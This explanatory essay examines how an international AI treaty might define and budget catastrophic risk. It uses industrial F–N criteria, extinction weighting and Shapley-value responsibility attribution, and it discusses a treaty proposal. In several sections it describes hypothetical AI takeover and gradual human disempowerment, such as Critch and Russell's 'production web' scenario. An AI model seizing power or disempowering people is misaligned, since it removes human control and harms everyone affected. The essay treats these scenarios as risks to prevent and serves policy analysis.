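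Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses one point on such a line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. The criterion comes from a study of industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The figure therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE cautions that it may not suit very different dangers, such as burst dams or stadium crushes.

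The British criterion also applies to one industrial activity at a time. If 1,000 sites each operated at the limit, the country would expect such an accident every five years. The criterion has limited force because, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the regulator does not enforce reductions in purely "societal" risk, which is the risk of many deaths in one accident rather than the risk to any one person.

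The traditional Dutch line for hazardous installations has a *C* of one in 1,000 and an *a* of 2. It allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 1,000 or more deaths once in a billion years. For 50 or more deaths, the limit is one in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times as strict as the British limit. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* calls the differences between regulators especially wide.

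TU Delft shows how the Dutch figure can follow from a national limit. An advisory committee on flood defences proposed a formula for dividing an acceptable national risk among *n* independent installations:

C = (100β ÷ (k√n))²

The factor *β* is smaller for risks that people do not choose and gain little from, and *k* represents aversion to large accidents. With *β* = 0.03, *k* = 3 and 1,000 installations, *C* is one in 1,000. Doubling the number of installations would halve the limit for each.

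This calculation assumes that accidents at different sites are independent. That is reasonable for chemical plants but doubtful for AI, because thousands of businesses may use copies of one model with the same flaw. A global budget would have to treat those businesses as a single source of risk, at least for failures that could affect them all at once.

The Dutch line was never a hard legal limit. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials, describes it as an orienting value that municipalities had some freedom in applying. It says the government changed its approach because F–N curves did not match how officials and citizens thought about danger. Under the new planning law, officials identify areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still consider the chance that ten or more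 people die, but *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) notes that the law no longer prescribes the calculated curve. Some local rules still use the old value. One in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette of Dutch municipalities, requires a fuller justification for new buildings where the risk exceeds it.

### Should large accidents count extra?

TU Delft explains the steep Dutch line by the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. People may consider an explosion that kills 1,000 worse than 1,000 fatal road accidents. The advisory committee built this attitude into its national limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly number of deaths varies, to the expected number:

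expected deaths + k × standard deviation

Suppose one plant has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 0.01% chance of an accident that kills 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first plant and 1 for the second. Adding three standard deviations (*k* = 3) to the expected toll gives scores of 0.31 and 3.01, so the second plant counts as almost ten times as bad.

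Large accidents also do damage that a death toll doesn't measure. They can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out whole families and leave a town unable to rebuild. Other countries can send doctors and food after an epidemic kills a million people in one country, but few would have help to spare if an epidemic killed 820 million people worldwide.

A steep line also favours designs with less potential for accidents that kill many people, as TÜV Rheinland points out. In AI, it might favour several separate systems for running power grids over one system that could shut them all down. This matters most when people can prevent a disaster but can do little to limit it once it starts. Momal's *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* develops a theory of aversion for such cases, based on the ideas of an early writer on nuclear safety. A panel of nuclear safety professionals tended to confirm those ideas. Their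 answers are evidence of how specialists judge accidents, though specialists may be wrong about how much aversion is justified.

The main objection is that a death is no worse for the victim when others die at the same time. If a regulator weighted each accident by the square of its deaths, one accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as a million accidents that each killed one. The regulator might then accept hundreds of thousands of extra deaths in small accidents to prevent the one large accident. If the public's aversion to large accidents comes partly from the news coverage they receive, it is a poor reason to accept so many extra deaths.

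Governments are not consistent about this either. *How safe is safe enough?* notes that the Dutch industrial criteria give extra weight to large accidents, but the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences give every death the same weight. It also warns that demanding uniform criteria for societal risk confuses equity with efficiency.

The objection is persuasive for accidents that kill between ten and 1,000 people, because a functioning country can recover from them. The argument for aversion is stronger when a disaster could destroy the institutions that people need to recover. For such disasters, a steeper line roughly accounts for harm that the death toll leaves out. Estimating that harm directly would be better, but nobody can do so with much confidence.

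### An F–N line for AI

To apply the method to AI, governments could start from a limit for events with at least 50 deaths and extend it to larger events:

F(N) = F(50) × (50 ÷ N)<sup>a</sup>

Suppose they accept one such event per century worldwide, so that F(50) is 1 in 100 per year. With a risk-neutral exponent of 1, the limit for an event that kills 820 million people, about a tenth of humanity, is:

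0.01 × 50 ÷ 820,000,000 ≈ 6 in 10 billion per year

That is about once in 1.6 billion years.

The LEAP experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe on this scale by the end of 2050 are 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If spread evenly over the 24.5 years after the survey, these come to about 0.04% and 0.2% per year, or about 700,000 and 3.4 million times the line.

The same panel's forecast for smaller events is much closer to the limit. The panel gives a 62% chance by 2050 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is about 3.9% per year, or four times the limit. It therefore seems to expect the frequency of AI disasters to fall with size much more slowly than the line requires. A curve through its forecasts would have an exponent of about 0.3 under slow progress and 0.2 under rapid progress. The comparison is rough, partly because the 62% includes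 costly events without deaths.

Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, small disasters could lower the risk of large ones, a dependence that an F–N line doesn't take into account.

Governments could instead start from extinction. A limit of one in a million per year sounds strict. With an exponent of 1, though, the same line would allow this many events with at least 50 deaths:

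0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 ÷ 50 = 164 per year

Governments would accept about one such event every two days, and at least 8,200 deaths a year. Even the much stricter limit Russell suggests for extinction, a chance of one in 100 million per year, would permit between one and two such events a year.

Changing the exponent matters just as much.

| Exponent | Limit for 820 million deaths, if events with 50 deaths may happen once a century | Limit for 50 deaths, if the risk of extinction may be one in a million per year |
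|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 405,000 years | Once in 78 years |
| 1 | Once in 1.6 billion years | 164 a year |
| 2 | Once in 27 quadrillion years | 27 billion a year |

The Dutch exponent of 2 gives absurd results at this scale. It would allow a catastrophe that kills 820 million people only once in about two million times the age of the universe, and no evidence could show that the world was meeting that limit. If the line instead starts from a limit on extinction, it would permit more deaths each year than there are people.

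A government might consider both one 50-death event per century and a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction reasonable starting points. The line that joins them has an exponent of about 0.49. Because this is below 1, the limit would allow more expected deaths per year from extinction than from small accidents, which is the opposite of aversion to large ones. LEAP's forecasts would still exceed this line, but by factors of about 130 and 680 instead of a million.

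The starting point and the exponent largely determine the result. A government could start from extinction to get a lenient limit on small events, or choose a low exponent to get a lenient limit on extinction. Industrial regulators face less of this problem because their accidents cover a much narrower range of severity, whereas 8.2 billion deaths is 164 million times as many as 50. A treaty should therefore use tiers, with a separate limit set for each of several levels of severity.

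### Should extinction outweigh everything else?

On an F–N line with an exponent of 1, extinction counts as ten times as bad as the death of 820 million people. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about future generations will think extinction is much more than ten times as bad.

If future people count in full, extinction outweighs almost everything else in a budget of expected harm. If the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives, as Bostrom estimates, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would amount to 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive. In the earlier choice between three policies, the weak open models would now rank above the strict access rules, because their chance of causing extinction is lower by one in a million, and that difference would outweigh the 260,000 extra deaths expected from lesser disasters. The expected-harm budget would therefore lead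 to nearly the same choices as absolute priority.

Absolute priority has some support outside philosophy. HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Jackson and colleagues point to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which forbid certain risks as intolerable instead of managing them.

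These precedents support banning particular activities, which is a narrower idea than giving the prevention of extinction absolute priority. A country can comply fully with a ban on landmines and then spend its money on hospitals, but it can't reduce the probability of extinction to exactly zero. Almost every policy might change that probability slightly, since even a school budget could affect how many safety researchers a country trains. Under absolute priority, lesser disasters would influence a decision only when the options carried exactly the same probability of extinction, which would almost never happen.

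The most serious objection is that if a tiny probability of the worst outcome overrides everything else, governments would have to follow estimates that nobody can check. Suppose officials can fund either a vaccine programme that will certainly save a million people or a project estimated to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the two are equally good by this reasoning. If an adviser raised the estimate to two in 10 billion, the officials would have to let the million die, even though no evidence about AI could show which figure was right.

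One reply is to cap the severity of the worst outcome. If extinction counted as 8.2 billion deaths, a one-in-a-million reduction in its probability would be worth 8,200 lives, and the strict access rules would again beat the weak open models. But a cap at this level leaves out future people. A higher cap would include some of them, but its level would be arbitrary.

Regulators could also ignore very small probabilities. The 2020 guide for Dutch officials proposed leaving out incidents less likely than once in a billion years when drawing the boundaries of danger areas. But a developer could get below such a cut-off by dividing a dangerous programme into parts. If a risk of one in 100 million were split equally among 100 projects, each would carry a risk of one in 10 billion, and regulators would ignore them all. Regulators could prevent this by applying the cut-off to the total risk, as long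 as someone keeps track of the total.

Discounting gives less weight to lives further in the future. If 130 million people are born every year forever and their lives lose 1% of their weight for each year of delay, all future births together count as:

130 million ÷ 0.01 = 13 billion lives

If future deaths were discounted, extinction would still be worse than the deaths of everyone alive today, but it would no longer outweigh everything else. However, a death 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a death today, although it would be just as bad for the person who died. A better reason to discount future deaths is the chance that humanity will have died out from another cause by then. If that chance were 0.1% per year, extinction would count as the loss of about 130 billion lives.

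Separate budgets avoid the problem without requiring an estimate of how much the future is worth. Extinction would have its own very low limit, and once the world was below it, a further tiny reduction would not take priority over preventing an epidemic. A government might then stop trying to reduce the risk as soon as it met the limit. HSE prevents this in industry by requiring that even a tolerable risk be as low as reasonably practicable. An AI treaty could require the same, so that countries kept taking cheap precautions against extinction but didn't have to give up everything else for them.

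This is the best of the replies, because governments can agree on a low ceiling for extinction even if they disagree about how much future people matter. HSE says there is no generally agreed weight for the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations, and governments are unlikely to agree on one for a treaty. They would still have to negotiate the ceiling.

The objection about tiny probabilities is also weaker today than it may seem. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2050 corresponds to about 0.04% per year, and the superforecasters' to about 0.001%. These are about 400 and 11 times a ceiling of one in a million per year. If the forecasts are even roughly right, extinction deserves great weight under any of the four designs that includes it, and the argument for this doesn't rely on tiny probabilities.

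### Counting a loss of power

An F–N line would not cover an AI takeover that killed nobody, because *N* would be zero. To include it, drafters must either convert the loss into an equivalent number of deaths or set a separate limit for it.

Converting disempowerment into deaths requires a weight for each person who loses power. Suppose AI permanently disempowers 8.2 billion people and each person's loss counts as a tenth of a death. The takeover then counts as 820 million deaths, and the risk-neutral line that starts from one event per century allows it 6 times in 10 billion years. If each loss counts as a hundredth of a death, the line allows it ten times as often. With an exponent of 2, the same change in weight allows it 100 times as often.

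The weight has no obvious source. Health economists weight illnesses by how much they reduce a person's quality of life, but people who lived under benevolent AI guardians might be healthier than before. A survey could ask what risk of death people would accept to keep control of their future. The answers would probably vary greatly between countries, and the survey would leave out later generations, who would also live without power.

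The 2026 Delphi survey used levels of harm defined by descriptions, and its top level included both a million deaths and a global collapse of democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey's results, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years as intolerable. That is plainly true of a disaster with a million deaths, since Britain's limit for 50 deaths at one site is one in 5,000 per year. But the British and Dutch criteria don't cover the loss of democratic rights, so they support applying this argument to political catastrophes only if the survey was right to put a collapse of democracy in the same level as a million deaths.

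Aviation offers a better model. The FAA lists crew incapacitation alongside deaths as a catastrophic effect, and it generally gives the same label to any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing. It does this without converting a loss of control into a number of deaths. However, a loss of control in the air matters mainly because the airplane will probably crash, while people may object to permanent AI rule even if nobody is ever hurt.

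Absolute priority would require drafters to rank extinction and disempowerment. If extinction came first, governments would have to hand power to AI guardians whenever that made extinction even slightly less likely. If disempowerment came first, they would have to accept a large increase in the risk of extinction to make disempowerment slightly less likely. Few people would accept both consequences, and many would reject either. If drafters put the two outcomes in the same tier, governments would have to treat one percentage point of extinction risk as equal to one percentage point of disempowerment risk.

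With separate budgets, governments could limit disempowerment directly, for example to a one in 100,000 chance per year, and set a different limit for extinction. The ratio between the limits would still partly reflect how bad they considered each outcome, but they wouldn't need to express a loss of power as an equivalent number of deaths. A takeover that also killed a million people would count under both the disempowerment limit and the mass death limit.

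## How the definition changes who appears responsible

Separate limits on extinction, takeover and mass death would put pressure on different people and companies. To reduce the risk of an AI takeover, a government would look first at the few companies with the most capable models. To reduce AI-assisted attacks, it would also have to deal with people who publish models for anyone to download, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the attackers.

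### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a terrorist plans a poisoning with the help of an AI model and buys the ingredients from a chemical supplier. The terrorist caused the attack, and the model's developer contributed to it. The supplier could have prevented it by checking the order, and the government had a duty to make suppliers check. People might call any of the four responsible, but in different senses.

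The 2026 Delphi survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes all three senses in its definition of responsibility. Causal influence is how much an actor causes or contributes to the harm, capability is the skills and resources needed to address the risk, and obligation is how much the actor should lead efforts to address it.

An actor can be responsible in one sense and not in another. A chip manufacturer that has never trained a model could slow AI development around the world. A small country with no AI industry has a duty to protect its citizens but can do little about models built elsewhere.

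Researchers can try to estimate how much each actor adds to a risk, but they can't calculate who has a duty to reduce it, because people also disagree about how much an actor's wealth, profit from the dangerous activity, and knowledge of the danger should count.

### From catastrophes to actors

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort AI's risks to society by who is accountable for them instead of by the size of the harm. They use a decision tree, like the diagrams safety engineers draw to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. The first branch depends on whether one identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If so, the classification then depends on what the group's members expected and intended.

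| Creators of the technology | Type of risk |
|---|---|
| No single accountable group | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Expected no major effect on society | Bigger than expected |
| Expected a major effect but no substantial risk | Worse than expected |
| Expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm | Willful indifference |
| Intended harm and were not acting for a state | Criminal weaponization |
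| Intended harm on behalf of a state | State weaponization |

A sudden AI takeover would usually have an identifiable creator, because only a few developers train models that might become capable of it. Several heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. If one of their systems took over, the event would count as willful indifference under the tree, since the company had foreseen the danger and built the system anyway. That label seems harsh for a company that spent heavily on safety research, but the tree has no branch for developers who foresee a risk and try to reduce it.

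*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe step by step from source to harm. In its takeover scenario, a single AI system does the damage, and most of the useful precautions come early, such as halting development before models can automate dangerous amounts of AI research. The developer is therefore both the main cause of the risk and the actor best placed to reduce it.

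Misuse involves more people. In Chin's biological example, a developer releases a tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release one. The developer could limit what the tool can do, a DNA supplier could refuse the order, and health officials could contain the outbreak. An attacker also needs more than knowledge. Chin notes that the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment.

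The decision tree is harder to apply to misuse because it classifies risks by the intentions of the AI's creators. Critch and Russell discuss criminals who repurpose other people's technology, for example by loading explosives onto delivery drones. But the drone company did not intend harm, so anyone using the tree has to decide whether to classify the event by the company's intentions or the criminal's.

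If smaller events count, the list of responsible actors grows again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel named infrastructure errors and military systems among the likely causes. Power companies, hospitals and armed forces would therefore share responsibility with AI developers, because these organizations decide where to install AI and whether anyone can override it.

A broad definition of global catastrophe would make actors with even less connection to AI development appear responsible. In one of Chin's scenarios, competition to build AI raises tension between countries until a minor incident starts a war, and the precautions against this are mostly diplomatic. In another, data centers increase carbon emissions, so the companies that supply their electricity are part of the cause. That kind of damage could count under the Delphi survey's rubric, because the highest level includes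 continent-scale devastation.

No single actor causes gradual disempowerment. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a story about a "production web". Companies automate their management because automated rivals are faster and cheaper, and companies that keep human managers fail. Automated mines, factories and freight companies then trade mainly with one another. By the time people realize that these companies no longer serve them, they depend too much on the companies to shut them down.

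The "flash crash" of May 2010 is a small precedent. Trading programs from many firms interacted and erased about $1 trillion of American share value within minutes, though prices soon recovered. Critch and Russell conclude that someone will eventually need to monitor how automated systems interact across the world, because the danger may not be visible to any single company.

### The same three actors under two definitions

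An invented example shows how much the definition can change each actor's share of a risk. A closed developer keeps its very capable models on its own servers and sells access to them. An open-weight developer publishes the numerical parameters, or weights, of somewhat less capable models, so anyone can download the models and remove their safeguards. A military uses AI to choose targets and control weapons. Each adds to the yearly probability of two bounded events.

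| Actor | Added risk of takeover | Share | Added risk of a mass-casualty event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | 0.20% | 74% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Open-weight developer | 0.02% | 7% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Military | 0.05% | 19% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Total | 0.27% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |

To find a share, divide one actor's added risk by the total:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 74%

The closed developer accounts for about three-quarters of the risk under one definition and a tenth under the other, even though everyone's behavior is the same in both cases.

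The shares affect who would have to act. Suppose a treaty requires the world to halve the risk of takeover, to 0.135%. Even if the open-weight developer and the military reduced their contributions to zero, the closed developer would still have to cut its own by about a third. If the treaty instead halved the risk of mass-casualty events, to 0.5%, the closed developer could shut down and the total would still be 0.9%. The open-weight developer would have to reduce its contribution, because that contribution alone exceeds the limit.

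Governments could also set a single limit on both events. If no takeover in the example also counts as a mass-casualty event, the closed developer's share of the combined risk is 24% and the open-weight developer's is 49%. If governments weighted a takeover as ten times as bad as a mass-casualty event, the shares would be 57% and 22%. The shares would be equal if a takeover counted about 2.8 times as much as a mass-casualty event. A dispute about how bad a takeover is could therefore also be about who should pay to prevent catastrophes.

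### When a catastrophe needs two actors

The example assumes that each actor's contribution is separate, but many catastrophes would require several actors. Suppose the open-weight developer's entire 0.6% comes from engineered epidemics, and attackers can start one only with both the developer's model and DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen its customers.

Under a but-for test, the developer is responsible for the full 0.6%, because without its model there would be no epidemic, and so is the supplier, for the same reason. The two contributions add up to 1.2%, twice the actual risk, so the test can't be used to divide the risk between them. It does correctly show that either actor could prevent the epidemics.

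The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, imagine that the actors arrive one at a time, in every possible order. Record how much each adds to the risk on arrival, then take the average:

- If the developer arrives first, it adds nothing, and the supplier then adds 0.6%.
- If the supplier arrives first, it adds nothing, and the developer then adds 0.6%.

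Each actor's average is 0.3%. The open-weight developer's share of the mass-casualty risk falls from 60% to 30%, which equals the military's share and the DNA supplier's new share.

The split can be unequal. If some attackers have enough training to succeed without the model, unscreened DNA alone might carry a risk of 0.2%. The supplier then adds 0.2% when counted first and 0.6% when counted second, for an average of 0.4%. The developer adds nothing when counted first and 0.4% when counted second, for an average of 0.2%.

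*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to two driverless cars that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, one would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the other a 40% chance. The car more likely to stop receives 0.64 of the responsibility and the other 0.24. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, because there was a 12% chance that both would have slid into the junction even if they had braked.

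This calculation combines causing a harm with being able to prevent it, which seems reasonable for cars. But in AI it could discourage companies from developing safeguards, because a company that developed good ones and failed to use them would receive a larger share of the responsibility than a company that never developed any. A treaty could avoid this by judging every company against the safeguards it could reasonably have developed. Mu and Najib do not present their method as a complete account of moral responsibility.

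*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises the related objection that the Shapley value can assign more blame to those who contribute more to a shared task. A cloud company that ran most of the world's AI would contribute to a large fraction of AI catastrophes, including some it could not have foreseen. Its causal share might be large, but few people would think its share of the blame was as large.

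Substitutes cause another problem. Suppose an attacker needs a capable model, and two developers offer equally good ones. Neither model passes the but-for test, because the attacker could use the other, so both developers could deny responsibility. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the risk to the attacker and one-sixth to each developer. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses an older measure, by Chockler and Halpern, that depends only on the size of the smallest group able to produce the result. That measure would give all three actors a score of one-half, even though the attacker is indispensable and neither developer is.

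However, a treaty can't assign two-thirds of a risk budget to a terrorist. If drafters treat attackers as part of the background and divide the risk only between the developers, each developer's share rises from one-sixth to one-half. The Shapley value is precise once someone has listed the actors, but a government could change the result by arguing about who belongs on the list.

### When no single actor makes a difference

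Nearly every company could say that its own decisions made no difference to gradual disempowerment. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes the same difficulty with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too. The group is clearly to blame, but each fisherman judged separately is almost blameless, because the fish would have died anyway.

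Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group's blame, which depends on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. The fishermen deserve little blame if they had no common language and no way to communicate, but much more if they could easily have agreed on a limit or asked politicians to impose one. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. If all the fishermen had the same options, each would receive a hundredth of it.

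Under this approach, responsibility for gradual disempowerment would depend on whether companies could have agreed to automate more slowly. A thousand competitors in fifty countries could hardly do so on their own. Governments could make it easier by passing laws that apply to all the companies, so some of the responsibility would move from the companies to the governments that could have coordinated them. Competing governments face the fishermen's problem too, unless they have a treaty.

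### Do duties follow causal shares?

The Delphi survey provides some evidence that duties change less than causal shares do. Experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

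The 24 risks included fraud, unemployment, environmental damage, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. These have very different causes, but the experts gave high ratings to the same two groups. This may be because a developer can reduce many risks at once by changing a single model, and because people expect governments to protect the public from dangers that governments did not create. MIT's summary compares this to aviation and medicine, where the public is most exposed to failures but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing them.

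The survey could not have detected the change in the invented example, though. It grouped closed and open-weight developers together, so a shift of responsibility from one to the other would not change the rating, and it had no separate category for armed forces. Respondents also gave one overall rating of responsibility, which combined causing a risk, being able to reduce it and having a duty to reduce it. A high rating for governments might mean that respondents thought governments cause a risk, but it more likely means that they thought governments should address it.

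Some experts disagreed with the majority in their written comments. One argued that calling governments responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes, because their role is to hold others responsible. Another thought that users should bear more responsibility than developers, since a knife maker held liable for every stabbing would eventually make only blunt knives. An expert on unemployment pointed out that nobody expects solar panel makers to look after coal miners who lose their jobs.

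A fourth expert thought that responsibility for weapons and cyberattacks should fall on whoever has control. That would mainly be the organizations that deploy AI, because they manage the passwords, the networks and the response to an attack. This principle helps assign practical tasks, but it would let a developer escape responsibility by publishing a model and so giving up control of it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so better data would not resolve it. It also warns of an "accountability sink", in which so many actors share responsibility that none of them accepts it. To avoid this, it recommends that developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors keep primary responsibility while others provide additional protection. Few participants would have had to carry out that recommendation themselves,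 since only 12 said they worked for a government and 9 for a frontier AI company. Most were from North America or Europe, so the ratings may not reflect how people in Asia or Africa would assign responsibility.

Based on the survey, people will probably expect the largest developers and the governments that regulate them to act, whatever catastrophe a budget covers. The definition has more effect on which developers must change their behavior, how much each must do, and which other industries must help.

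### Why states may prefer different definitions

Causal shares become a diplomatic issue when the actors are in different countries. Suppose the closed developer and the military in the example belong to Country A and the open-weight developer to Country B. Country A then accounts for 93% of the takeover risk but only 40% of the mass-casualty risk. If the military belonged to Country B instead, Country A's shares would fall to 74% and 10%.

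In late 2026, the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. American negotiators might therefore prefer a definition based on misuse, which draws attention to models that anyone can download, while Chinese negotiators might prefer one based on takeover, which draws attention to the most capable systems. This is an inference from the two countries' interests, not a report of their positions. Those interests are also mixed. Some American companies publish open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B, and China would suffer along with everyone else if terrorists used a Chinese model to start a pandemic.

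Countries with large armed forces might agree to a treaty that exempts every signatory's lawful government activity, much as California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Removing the military from the example would raise the open-weight developer's share of the mass-casualty risk from 60% to 86%, and the closed developer's from 10% to 14%. Both companies would appear responsible for more of the risk, even though the danger they created was the same.

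Climate policy has a similar problem. The United States is responsible for about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels since the nineteenth century, more than any other country. Including deforestation and methane lowers its share of past warming and raises the shares of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, where people have cleared large areas of forest. If the count of fossil carbon dioxide begins in 1990 instead, China's total is larger than America's. Each method is reasonable, but governments know in advance which one favors them.

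Responsibility for AI risk is harder to divide than responsibility for climate change because it depends on forecasts rather than past emissions. A government that disliked its share could challenge the definition of catastrophe, the forecast or the method of division. It would help to agree on all three before calculating any country's share, but each government already has a rough idea of how large its share would be.

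### A treaty built around takeover

The choice of which catastrophe to prevent affects a treaty's rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly responds to the risk of AI takeover. The researchers think humanity could probably survive misuse, economic disruption and wars involving AI, but might never recover if AI systems disempowered it.

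They therefore want to stop anyone from training much more capable models. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. Owners would have to use monitored facilities for any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

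These rules would fall mainly on companies that train large models, owners and manufacturers of advanced chips, and some AI researchers. The United States and China would lead the coalition because most frontier development happens there. The drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Neither country could solve the problem alone, just as neither of two developers with interchangeable models could stop an attacker by withdrawing its own.

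A treaty built around misuse would need different rules. The proposal would let people keep using existing AI, including some capable open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took several times more computation to train than the proposal would allow for a new model, but a ban on future training would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker could run many such models on fewer than 16 chips. To reduce that risk, governments would have to regulate DNA suppliers, protect computer networks and prepare for epidemics.

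The drafters reply that a halt would also reduce misuse. They are right about future models, because a halt would prevent more dangerous ones from being built. But a halt would do much less about misuse of today's models, or about AI errors in power stations and hospitals.

The proposal also assigns a large role to chip owners, although the Delphi experts rated companies that provide computing power and data comparatively low on responsibility. The survey grouped those companies together, so the experts might have rated chip owners differently if asked about them separately. The drafters chose chips because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialized ones that come from a small number of manufacturers and that inspectors can find and count, not because chip owners are especially to blame. A company that rents out computers might therefore face some of the treaty's strictest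 inspections because it is well placed to help prevent a takeover, even if it adds little to the risk.
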